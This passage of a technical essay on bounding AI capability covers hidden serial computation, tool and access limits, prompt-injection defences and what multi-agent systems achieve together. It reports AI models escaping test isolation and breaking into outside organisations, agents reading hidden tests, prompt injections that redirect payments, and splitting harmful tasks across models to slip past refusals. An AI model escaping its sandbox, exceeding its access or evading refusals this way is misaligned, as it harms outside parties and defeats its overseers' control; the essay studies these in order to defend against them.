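If people can't read those numbers, all 48 rounds form one hidden computation. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound of 608,016 operations for it. That is 28.6 times the bound of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary language model on which DiffusionGemma is based. If people can read the numbers, the longest hidden path covers one round and the bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times the ordinary model's. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, so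 the bound of 608,016 is about three times too high for normal use.

The researchers tested which case applies by restricting each blend to the eight most likely tokens, or to tokens with a probability of at least 3%. The model's scores in programming, mathematics and science stayed the same. The remaining tokens were usually candidates for the final text at that position or nearby. When the researchers kept eight tokens at every position, many were arbitrary, because the model often gave one token nearly all the probability and the other seven had little weight.

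This is good evidence that people can read DiffusionGemma's intermediate states, but the researchers could collect it only after the model existed. They warn that heavy reinforcement learning or a different architecture could make a later model's hidden states much harder to read. Even readable states don't fully explain how the model reached its answer, because any token can change in any round and later tokens can influence earlier ones.

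Their figures also show why a designer has to calculate the depth of each design separately. Engels and colleagues calculated a bound of 13,750 for Gemma 4 31B, which uses all its weights for each token. The bound is higher for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a smaller mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its weights for each token, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues had suggested that such models are probably shallower than ordinary ones.

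Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a rule that a developer can apply before training. They work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their rule counts a model's written tokens as readable under three conditions:

1. The model first learned to produce them by imitating material that people understand, such as text, computer code or images.
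2. The developer added no new symbols or hidden numbers to what the model can output.
3. The developer didn't train the model to use the tokens as a code for some other kind of data.

Without the third condition, a developer could meet the other conditions by training a model to turn its internal numbers into paragraphs of text and back again between passes. The text would look like written reasoning but might mean nothing to a reader.

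Under this rule, DiffusionGemma has a high depth because hidden numbers pass between its rounds. Sheffield and colleagues think it unlikely that research on reading such numbers can fully replace written reasoning, and they expect it to work less well on larger models. Engels and colleagues have the better evidence about DiffusionGemma itself, but it comes from testing the finished system. Someone who has to state a limit before a system exists can't run those tests and needs a rule like Redwood's.

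Under the rule, a chain of thought counts as readable even if later training turns it into gibberish, because nobody can know in advance whether that will happen. A low depth therefore doesn't guarantee that people will understand what the model writes.

### Comparing depths between models

Sheffield and colleagues also count operations differently. They let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can often do the work of several in the earlier method. For Gemma 3 1B, a model with 22 layers of one kind and 4 of another, they get

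$$22 \times 73 + 4 \times 79 + 32 = 1{,}954,$$

where the last term covers the choice of the next token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the same model at 4,490. A depth therefore means little without the counting method, and the Redwood researchers recommend stating a secret model's depth as a multiple of a public model's.

For a standard transformer, their count is roughly

$$L\,(4\lceil\log_2 D\rceil + \lceil\log_2 T\rceil + 17),$$

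where the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 100 layers, 16,384 values per position and a context of about a million tokens has a depth of about 9,300. Doubling the number of values adds 400, while doubling the number of layers adds another 9,300. Developers can therefore make a model much larger without making it much deeper, and so far they have. Among open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights in use, so a model with 16 times as many is only about twice as deep. If training budgets keep growing as they have, depth should rise by about 22% a year. No open model that reasons in writing has a depth above 17,000 by this count.

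Counting the operations on a model's longest path can overstate how much hidden reasoning the model could do. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, 12,200 of these operations come from a small normalisation procedure that is repeated many times in each of the 61 layers. The procedure handles only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned weights, so no hidden reasoning can take place in it. The count is more accurate for Mamba models, whose depth is only moderately higher than a transformer's. They might seem very deep because they normally run as recurrent networks, but a shallow parallel calculation gives the same result.

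### The dispute over Astra

Opaque serial depth became a public issue in September 2026, when the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model used "recurrent depth". In this design, also called a looped transformer, the model runs some of its layers several times before producing each token.

Safety researchers were alarmed. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt said the news, if true, might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the design "potentially reckless". He said written reasoning had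 been one of the only ways to work out what happened in July, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that monitoring the chain of thought was fragile and becoming harder, but for reasons unrelated to architecture.

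Looping doesn't remove a model's chain of thought. It adds hidden computation before each token, as extra layers would. Some of the alarm came from misunderstanding this, as when Kahn writes that a looped model's only readable output is its final answer. Pachocki was right to answer in terms of depth, because a model that runs 32 layers twice is about as deep as one that runs 64 layers once.

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's design, so outsiders can't work out Astra's depth from the answer's "factor of two". Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were no deeper than GPT-4, and perhaps shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. They also note that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of OpenAI's earlier models. The cause is unclear, though greater depth could be part of it.

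Greenblatt also worried that the number of loops might be easy to raise. A developer has to train a new model to deepen an ordinary transformer, but may be able to deepen a looped one by changing a setting, perhaps with a little more training. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) gives the example of Huginn, an earlier research model that could make good use of 64 loops even though its developers had rarely trained it with that many. The post offers a guess that Astra uses three or four, and leaves open whether hundreds would be practical in a large model. Anyone who claims a limit for a looped model therefore has to state the highest number of loops and what prevents it from being raised. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and called for an industry standard.

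### What a model can do within the bound

Depth matters for safety mainly because some harmful plans seem to need a long chain of reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a theoretical result about planning a series of decisions whose outcomes are partly random. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size can't solve such problems in general. The researchers infer that a shallow network would struggle to plan much before it writes anything.

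Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, doubts that the bounds on real models are low enough for this. Experts in circuit complexity told Irving that a bound on depth has to be very low to be of much use. Irving calls a bound in the hundreds "a fake bound", and the post on Astra takes this to mean hundreds of layers. The objection is strong, because a limit of 11,662 operations rules out a task only if someone shows that the task needs more than that, and the theorems about $\mathsf{TC}^0$ don't supply such numbers.

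Measurements give a rough idea of what models can do in the space they have. Researchers have estimated time horizons for models that have to answer without any written reasoning. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, whose author took part in that work, a model needs only about 1.3 times as many layers to double its horizon. If this relationship holds steadily, the horizon grows as

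$$L^{\,\ln 2/\ln 1.3} \approx L^{2.6},$$

so doubling the number of layers multiplies the horizon by about six. By that estimate, "within a factor of two" could cover a large increase in hidden reasoning. The author is not very confident in the figure, because the experiments on open models had several confounding factors, and expects extra loops to help less than extra layers.

Such measurements are also hard to interpret. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a model may perform below its ability when it has to answer at once. Fine-tuning could bring out its best performance, but it could also teach the model something new. Researchers have trained models to do in a single pass what had taken several written steps. A developer can therefore increase what a model does without writing out steps, even though its depth, and so the structural limit, stays the same.

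### Total computation and the translation service

A bound on each step does little to limit a model that may take as many steps as it likes. As the theory shows, a transformer with a polynomial number of intermediate tokens can in principle solve everything in $\mathsf{P}$, which covers most of what computers do in practice. Extra steps also help in practice, as they did when testers raised GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort on ARC-AGI-3's standard harness. A designer who wants to limit capability has to cap the whole budget. If each forward pass has depth at most $d$ and the model writes at most $m$ tokens, the longest chain of operations it can perform is at most

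$$m \times d.$$

Suppose the translation service runs on a standard transformer as deep as Gemma 3 27B, with no loops or hidden memory. The scaffold stops the output at twice the length of the document. For a 1,000-token document, the model makes at most 2,000 passes and performs at most about 23 million operations in a row. The service's owner can state this limit before it translates anything, and the limit holds for every prompt.

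An ordinary processor performs 23 million operations in a fraction of a second. The service can't simulate a machine for a billion steps if there is no shortcut to the result. But a short malicious program may take only a few hundred tokens, and if the model has memorized similar programs from its training, each token may need little computation. The limit doesn't restrict what the model can learn in training, so it barely supports the claim that the service can't write malicious code.

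The limit also does not restrict work done in parallel. A single pass over a long document is shallow, but it involves an enormous number of calculations, which the model can use to compare many possibilities at once. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest a second measure, the most computation a system can perform without passing anything through readable text. A group of models that exchange hidden numbers could score far higher on this measure than a single model.

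The limit does help the owner oversee the model. If a calculation needs more than about 11,600 operations in a row, part of it has to pass through the output, which the owner can record. A customer could ask for long translator's notes and get the model to reason in them, but the owner could read the notes unless the model had learned to write them in a code.

The cap on output also applies to each request separately. If a customer sends the translation back as a new document, the model gets another 2,000 passes, and 2,000 such rounds would allow about 46 billion operations in a row. To keep the total low, the owner has to limit how much text each customer can process and assume that customers can't get around the limit by opening more accounts.

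## Limiting tools, memory and access to the outside world

A translation service that writes a malicious program can't run it if nothing connects its output to a computer that executes code. The owner can therefore limit what the service does by restricting its tools, memory and access to the outside world, whatever the model has learned.

1. List every affordance. Tools are the obvious ones, but the list also includes passwords, network connections, stored memory and every person or program that receives the output.
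2. Grant the fewest that the task needs.
3. Trace what each one lets the system reach. If the service can write to a folder, and a backup program copies that folder to a public website, the service can publish.
4. Check the deployed system against the list. Testers working from inside the running system try things that aren't on the list, such as opening a connection to an outside address.

### Least privilege

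In computer security, granting only what a task needs is called least privilege, a principle Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies it to agents at five levels. For the translation service, these levels might look like this.

| Level | What the owner limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which tools the system has | A file reader but no email |
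| Calls | When it may use a tool | Only while a job is open |
| Arguments | What a call may contain | Only names of files from this job |
| Data | How much a tool returns | One glossary entry, not the whole glossary |
| Delegation | What it may pass on to another system | Nothing |

In practice, people grant far more access than is needed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites tests in which six of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) describes instructions and further training that encourage agents to prefer weaker tools. Leaving out the powerful tool is more reliable, because a cleverly worded document might undo that preference.

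### Doing a task without learning from it

Memory is an easy affordance to overlook. Drexler points out that it is a distinct part of a digital system, so a designer can separate doing a task from learning across tasks. The translation service could start every job with the same weights and an empty memory, and erase everything once it returns the document. If $x_t$ is the document in job $t$ and $m_t$ is what the service has kept from earlier jobs, then apart from chance its output changes from

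$$y_t = f(x_t, m_t) \quad \text{to} \quad y_t = f(x_t).$$

If a service keeps no memory between jobs, tests run before its release still describe it after a million jobs. With a memory, each job can change how the service handles the next one. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that stores an invoice containing an attacker's bank account on Monday. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed, and the money goes to the attacker.

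The owner can still improve the service by collecting corrections, training a new version on them and testing that version before release. The service's capabilities then change only when the owner updates it.

### From a glossary to a code interpreter

Suppose the owner adds a glossary lookup to keep legal terms consistent. The model supplies a term, and the tool returns the approved translation or nothing. A call to a glossary with 50,000 entries has at most 50,001 possible results and changes nothing outside the service.

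The owner still has to check where the glossary is stored and who can change it. If it is on another company's server, every lookup sends that company a few words of the customer's document, so even a tool that only reads can leak information. If the model can add entries, the glossary becomes a memory that carries text from one customer to another. A read-only copy on the owner's machine avoids both problems.

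Next, the owner adds a file reader for contracts that refer to appendices. It opens only the files the customer uploaded for the current job. The worst the service can do with it is put text from one of the customer's files into that same customer's translation. If the tool accepted any file name, it could also open other customers' contracts and the owner's passwords.

With these two tools, the owner can still list every effect the service can have. It returns text to the customer, and the text can draw on the document, the glossary, the uploaded files and whatever is in the weights.

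A code interpreter runs programs that the model writes, which would help with converting tables and checking totals. Although it adds only one line to the list of tools, there are about $10^{2000}$ possible programs a thousand characters long, and longer ones can carry out almost any computation. If the interpreter can open files, the model can use it to get around the file reader's restriction. The service's limit of about 23 million operations in a row also no longer applies to the system as a whole, because a program can perform billions while the model waits for the result.

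The owner could check each program before running it, but *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that any checker that approves every safe program also approves some unsafe ones. Consider a program that searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and deletes the customer's files if it finds one. It is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. A checker that approved every safe program but no unsafe ones would also have to recognise every computation that never ends, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 is impossible.

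A time limit makes the question answerable in principle. However, Pérez-Acle also proves that for some programs, any checker that is always right needs nearly the whole time limit, so it saves little time compared with running the program. This is a worst-case result. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the problem was rare and came mainly from programs designed to defeat the checker. A cautious owner could approve only programs built from a short list of harmless operations, though this would reject many safe ones.

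The owner can also limit the interpreter's surroundings instead of its programs. Girrens and Wang, for example, can run each tool in a temporary container with no network access, read-only files and a time limit. If the container works, only text comes out, which the service could already return. The effects are again easy to list, but the service can do more than before, because it can now test a malicious program and fix the mistakes before handing it over.

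### Fixing the plan before the model reads the data

The file reader also exposes the model to text that may have been written by someone other than the owner or the customer. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in an email, web page or document, and the model follows it as though the user had given it. For example, an agent that can read email and make payments might follow a hidden instruction to pay a stranger.

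*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a design that uses ordinary code to prevent untrusted text from taking control. As Girrens and Wang describe it, one model turns the user's request into a program without seeing any tool results. Another model reads the untrusted text but has no tools and can't change the program. The software that runs the program records where each piece of data came from and who may receive it. Before a tool call, it checks these records against the owner's rules for that tool.

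This guarantees that untrusted text can't rewrite the plan, however persuasive the text is. But the text can still supply values that the plan uses. If the plan is to pay the account named on an invoice, an attacker can redirect the payment just by changing the account number. The rules have to catch this case, so the strength of the guarantee depends on them.

SPA, Girrens and Wang's own design, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It gives each piece of data $v$ a level of secrecy $c(v)$ and a level of trust $i(v)$. Anything computed from several pieces is as secret as the most secret of them and as trustworthy as the least trusted. In the simplest case, where the levels form a single scale, data may go to a tool $f$ only if

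$$c(v) \le c_{\max}(f) \quad \text{and} \quad i(v) \ge i_{\min}(f),$$

where $c_{\max}(f)$ is the most secret data the tool may receive and $i_{\min}(f)$ is the least trust it accepts. Asking a model to summarise an untrusted email doesn't make the summary trusted. Stored data keeps its labels, so the invoice from Monday is still untrusted on Tuesday.

A plan made in advance suits only some tasks. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define the difference precisely. Let $S(d)$ be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the data turns out to be $d$. The task is data-independent if

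$$\bigcap_{d} S(d) \neq \varnothing,$$

which means that at least one sequence works whatever the data contains. Forwarding a report passes this test, since the agent can send the file without looking inside. Doing everything on a to-do list fails it, because the agent has to read the list to know what to do.

Translation is close to the ideal case. The service reads the file, extracts the legal terms, looks them up, translates the text and returns it. These steps are the same whatever terms the document contains, so the owner can write the plan once, in ordinary code, and give the model that reads the document no tools. A hidden instruction in the document could still spoil the translation, since that model writes it, but it couldn't make the service open another file.

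### What fixed plans cost

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks such as paying bills and answering messages, with attackers' instructions planted in the data. Girrens and Wang used it to test four versions of SPA with GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model.

| Version of SPA | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 53.0% | 0.4% |
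| Fixed plan with checks on data | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed plan, tool descriptions hidden | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| Fixed plan with both protections | 6.7% | 0.0% |

The checks on data stopped the only four of 949 attacks that still succeeded without them, but they also blocked nearly half of the useful tasks. They rejected about 53% of the plans, usually because a plan passed outside information to a tool that required trusted input. Legitimate tasks such as paying a genuine invoice involve the same step. The table may understate the benefit of the checks, since the benchmark's attacks mostly plant instructions and only weakly test the defence against data that does harm later.

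Hiding the tool descriptions from the model protects against a malicious tool with a misleading description. But the model then has to plan with made-up tools, and in about three-quarters of runs the software couldn't match these to real ones.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that CaMeL and Costa and colleagues' design, FIDES, reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They argue that the usual comparison is unfair because researchers test the protected agent without human help, while the unprotected one would need a person to approve every payment and message to be equally safe. Without approvals, an ordinary agent running on OpenAI's o3-mini completed 24.3% of tasks, FIDES 50.1% and their own design, Prudentia, 59.1%. Prudentia does better than FIDES because its planning model is given the rules and searches for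 a plan that satisfies them.

This is a good argument for an owner who would otherwise have someone approve each action, but not for one who would have let the unprotected agent run alone, because the protected agent completes fewer tasks. Kolluri and colleagues also note that their guarantee covers attacks but not the model's own mistakes, so an agent that misunderstands a request can still send the wrong message.

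The losses are largest where the next step depends on what the last one revealed. *Twin Agent* (2026) notes that plans made in advance suit software engineering less well, because an agent has to keep inspecting results and changing its approach. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Its planner writes branches for all the situations it expects, which keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. Attackers can't add a branch, but they may be able to change what the screen shows so that the agent takes the branch they prefer.

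### Intended and actual access

All of these designs assume that the system has only the access its owner thinks it has. Let $A$ be the affordances on the owner's list and $A'$ the ones the deployed system really has. A limit derived from the list holds only if

$$A' \subseteq A.$$

This condition failed in tests at Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew this.

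Anthropic later found a fourth incident, which its first search of the records had missed. It dated from January, about six months before the company discovered any of the incidents. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either. So a gap between intended and actual access can go unnoticed for months.

The sentence about internet access in the instructions described $A$ but did not change $A'$. It may have made matters worse by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. In a later assessment, Anthropic blamed the models too, for recklessness and for reading the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. But a working barrier would have stopped the models whatever they believed, and Anthropic also concluded that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

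Barriers can also fail when they are configured correctly. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July had first escaped from an isolated test through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a review of the company's internal tests found no such escapes from its isolation software, but did find several misconfigurations that models had used, though without compromising anything outside.

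Flaws in the software that restricts a model's tools and access matter more as models improve. A strong model that is stuck on its task is likely to look for an open connection that a weak model may never discover. A restriction on tools is therefore independent of the model's abilities only if the software that enforces it has no flaws the model can find.

Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks its testing partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. Anthropic's own computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, so a connection that someone forgets about stays closed.

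Another response is to make the enforcing software small enough to verify. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) ran agents on seL4, a formally verified microkernel. Each agent and each tool has its own compartment, and an agent can call only the tools that a specification grants it before the system starts. The kernel enforces this specification, so an agent's actual access should match it unless the kernel, the hardware or the setup has a fault.

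Alhindi tested this on banking and messaging tasks from AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini. Attacks succeeded in 48% of cases when the agent had every function, and in 7% when it had only the functions its task needed. Under attack, the model tried 2,095 times to call a function it didn't have, and the kernel blocked every call. Without an attack, the agent completed 58% of its tasks with the limited set of functions and 68% with all of them, but with only 37 tasks, this difference could be due to chance.

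Alhindi then replaced the model with a script that made every call an attack needed. The kernel still blocked 73% of the attacks. The rest used only functions that the task required, such as sending money, but made the attacker the recipient. Least privilege can't prevent this at the level of tools, so the owner also has to restrict the arguments passed to those functions.

These results are a best case, because Alhindi took each task's permissions from the benchmark's own solution. An owner who has to grant permissions before knowing the task would grant more. The prototype also ran in a configuration that seL4's proofs don't cover. A complete list for a team of five agents and five tools came to 60,207 lines, so people would instead read the short policy file behind it and trust the software that expands it.

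### Effects and abilities

Restricting tools limits a system's effects and leaves the model's abilities in its weights. If $M$ is the model and $A$ its affordances, the owner has put a bound on

$$C\big((M, A),\, T\big)$$

for a task $T$ such as sending an email. Someone who adds an email tool, or copies the weights and connects them to one, has built a different system, and the bound doesn't apply to it. Tests of the restricted service may also badly understate what the new system can do, as the effect of the harness on GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score suggests. The limit therefore depends on keeping the weights secret and on controlling who may add tools.

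Removing tools also doesn't limit what customers do with the output. The translation service can't run a malicious program, but if it writes one, a customer can run it. Removing tools therefore strongly supports the claim that the service won't attack another computer by itself, but gives almost no support to the claim that it can't write malicious code.

For a service under one operator, though, a limit on effects may be all that matters. A bank that has its contracts translated wants the service not to send them to anyone else. If the service has no route to the outside, the model's ability to write emails doesn't matter to the bank. The operator holds the weights, chooses the tools and can check both. The limit covers every prompt, and nobody has to understand the neural network to apply it. It's also much cheaper than training a new model.

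This reply is convincing when the feared harm is something the system would do directly. It fails when the text itself is harmful, such as instructions for making a weapon. It also gives the public little reassurance if the developer publishes the weights, or sells access to thousands of companies that each connect their own tools. Even a single operator will feel pressure to add tools that customers ask for. An owner who adds the code interpreter has to repeat all four steps, because the old list no longer describes the service.

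## Predicting what several limited components can do together

Some of the tools that customers ask for will be services with their own models. The owner may have a sound limit on what the translation model can do, and on what each service it calls can do, but not on what they can do together.

### Chains and loops

Suppose a document passes through 20 stages, each of which succeeds 99% of the time. If the failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds with probability

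$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82.$$

Even if the failures aren't independent, the chance that at least one stage fails can't exceed the sum of their separate chances of failing, which is 20%, so the chain succeeds at least 80% of the time. This assumes that each stage is still 99% reliable on the previous stage's output, which may be messier than the test data.

Upper limits don't combine in this way. Suppose a generator writes a working program in 1% of its attempts, and a checker recognises a working program every time but can't write one. A simple loop runs the generator up to 300 times and stops when the checker accepts a program. The pair succeeds with probability

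$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95.$$

Limiting one component's success rate to 1% and the other's to zero put almost no limit on the pair. As the earlier calculation for the translation service showed, 300 failed tests can't rule out a success rate of about 1%. A component could therefore fail all 300 and still be most of what someone needs to build a system that nearly always succeeds.

The same thing can happen without repetition. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, considers one component with ability $u_1$, another with ability $u_2$, and a forbidden ability $f$ that takes both:

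$$u_1 \wedge u_2 \Rightarrow f.$$

Neither component can reach $f$ alone, but the two together can. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) points out that this follows from any rule that needs two inputs at once. The mathematics is simple, and Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied similar combinations of privileges for decades. The more useful finding is that such rules are common, since 42.6% of about 900 recorded tasks involving several tools included a step with more than one prerequisite.

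Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten components have $2^{10} - 10 - 1 = 1{,}013$ combinations of two or more, and an eleventh component raises the number to 2,036.

### How a system gets past the limits of its parts

The loop above is an example of search with checking. Its strength depends on the checker. Suppose the generator succeeds with probability $p$, and the checker accepts every good answer but also a fraction $\epsilon$ of the bad ones. The first answer it accepts is then right with probability

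$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\epsilon}.$$

With $p$ at 1%, the share of accepted answers that are correct is 91% if the checker accepts one in 1,000 bad answers, 50% if it accepts one in 100, and 9% if it accepts one in ten. Search therefore works best where checking is easy and almost perfect, as it is for programs that someone can run and proofs that a computer can verify. On those tasks, a generator's low success rate is weak evidence that the combined system will fail.

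In September 2026, many agents working in an internal OpenAI system proved that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, which settled a question that had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a version of the proof that a computer can check using the proof checker Lean. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group that produced the final proof had around 10,000 agents working at once. A short test of one of those agents would probably have been a poor predictor of what the group could do.

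Components can also combine the information they hold. In a small example from *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), three agents each hold one random bit, and the right answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits are ones. All three together can work out the answer, but any two can only guess, so an owner who tested every pair would miss this capability.

Still, missing information is the one kind of limit that carries over from the parts to the whole. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that when all the agents have received the same evidence, their messages can't add any information about the answer. Likewise, a group of services can't reveal a customer's contract if none of them has it, however they are arranged. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) argues similarly that one ideal agent with the full text would do at least as well as a team that passes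 summaries, because a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it came from.

As with a single model, this doesn't cover skills, because agents that have all read the same document may still do more with it by using more computation.

A user can also divide a forbidden task into pieces, some of which look harmless. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that this can work even when each model is safe by itself. In the experiments, strong models refused harmful tasks they were capable of doing, while weaker models complied but often failed. The researchers gave the difficult but harmless part of each task to a strong model and the rest to a weak one. With one pair of models, this succeeded 43% of the time on a harmful programming task, while neither model alone got much above 3%.

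The gain varied between pairs. One weak model already succeeded alone about a quarter of the time, and help from the strongest model raised this to about half. Another language model judged the results, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that human experts would have been better. But a somewhat unreliable judge is not an easy explanation for a jump as large as the one from 3% to 43%.

Better refusal training wouldn't have prevented the misuse, because the strong model did only harmless work. A structural limit might have, since a model that had never learned to program couldn't have done that work. But the work was ordinary programming, so the designer would have had to give up a useful skill to impose the limit.

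Later work extends the concern from models to the add-on skills that agents load. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) proves that every skill in a safe combination is safe, but that individually safe skills can be unsafe together. Someone who vets skills one at a time therefore misses abilities that appear only when an agent has several of them.

The fourth route is shared memory, and Alan Turing's theoretical computer of 1936 shows how much it can add. Alone, a control unit with a fixed number of internal states can't check whether an arbitrarily long text has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. With an unlimited tape to write on, it can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. Similarly, a service that erases its own memory after each call can still build on earlier work if another service keeps its notes.

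Zarov and colleagues trained agents that share files and a message board and can read each other's working. They all use the same weights and differ only in what they have read and been told to do. A lead agent with up to eight specialists scored 39.0% on a set of difficult mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8% for a single agent. Much of the improvement seems to come from extra computation. Across 12 benchmarks, a single agent that could write as much text as the whole team achieved about four-fifths of the team's gain, though it took about three times as long.

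Shared storage can also give agents access to things that nobody meant to share. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), a study of teams of programming agents, reports that teams of eight read about 39 files per run, only about 15 of them in their own workspace. Most of the others were files such as the reference solution, the hidden tests and other teams' work.

### Forecasting how well a team will perform

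Even if limits on the components don't limit the whole system, measurements of the components might help forecast what the system can do. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from three companies on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web browsing and software engineering. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, giving each the same total computation. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and software combined their answers. In the others, the agents reported to a coordinator, debated with one another, or did both.

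A coordinated team of agents raised the average score on financial analysis by 81%, because they could study company filings, news and operations in parallel. But on a planning game where each step depends on the last, agents that worked separately lowered the score by 70%.

Kim and colleagues then fitted a formula with 20 parameters to the 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team. On combinations left out of the fitting, the formula had an $R^2$ of 0.373, where 1 means perfect forecasts and 0 means forecasts no better than the average score. An earlier version of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which used four benchmarks instead of six, reported a higher $R^2$ of 0.513. A simpler formula that used only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents had an $R^2$ of 0.360, so measuring how the agents worked together improved the forecasts very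 little.

The full formula did better at choosing between arrangements, picking the best one for 87% of the combinations left out of the fitting. It did worse with three newer models, which the researchers tested on web browsing.

| Model | Single agent, forecast | Single agent, actual | Coordinator and debate, forecast | Coordinator and debate, actual | Best team, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
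| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 45% | 56% | 39% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 52% | 36% | 56% | 44% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52% | 34% | 56% | 40% | 48% |

For all three models, the formula's top-ranked team had both a coordinator and debate, but a simpler team did better each time. With GPT-5.2, the top-ranked team also did worse than a single agent. The average error over all 15 forecasts was 7.7 percentage points.

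A simpler rule was that adding agents seldom helped once a single agent scored above about 45%. On two of the benchmarks, this rule correctly predicted in 94% of cases whether a team would help. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), describes it as a practical rule for choosing a system, not a universal law.

Other researchers forecast narrower quantities. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, estimate how many independent opinions a team is worth. If the answers of $N$ agents have correlation $\rho$, the effective number is

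$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho},$$

which never exceeds $1/\rho$ if the correlation stays the same as the team grows. From trials with at most five agents, they predicted the effective size of teams of up to 30 with an average error of no more than 12%. On difficult arithmetic problems, 30 agents that debated gave the variety of fewer than two independent answers. When each agent reconsidered only its own answer, the figure was about six. A designer can't use the lower figure as a limit, because a user who wants more variety can simply keep the agents apart.

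It is also possible to predict how mistakes spread. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, put an error into the input of a system and measured how much of it each agent passed on. For a simple chain with one kind of error, their method amounts to

$$\hat{y} = m_n \cdots m_2\, m_1\, z,$$

where $z$ is the size of the original error and $m_i$ the share that agent $i$ passes on. If each of five agents passes on 80%, about a third of the error reaches the end. The full method handles several kinds of error and branching workflows. Its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a regression that ignored the individual agents.

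This is good evidence that tests of separate components can show which systems are most vulnerable to errors, at least when the designer knows the workflow in advance. However, tracking risk across several steps doesn't always add much. In *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), it improved the detection of likely errors in sequential systems by only 0.03, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

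Poor results from a team, like poor results from a single model, don't establish an upper limit on what it can do. Zarov and colleagues' message board and management tools helped their trained model but lowered the scores of two other models on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Someone who had tested only those two models might have concluded that teamwork was useless.

In an audit of nine studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi looked at 123 cases where a team of agents had beaten a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could also produce several answers and combine them. A designer who limits the number of agents but not the number of attempts may therefore have limited the less important quantity.

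### Experts and removable modules

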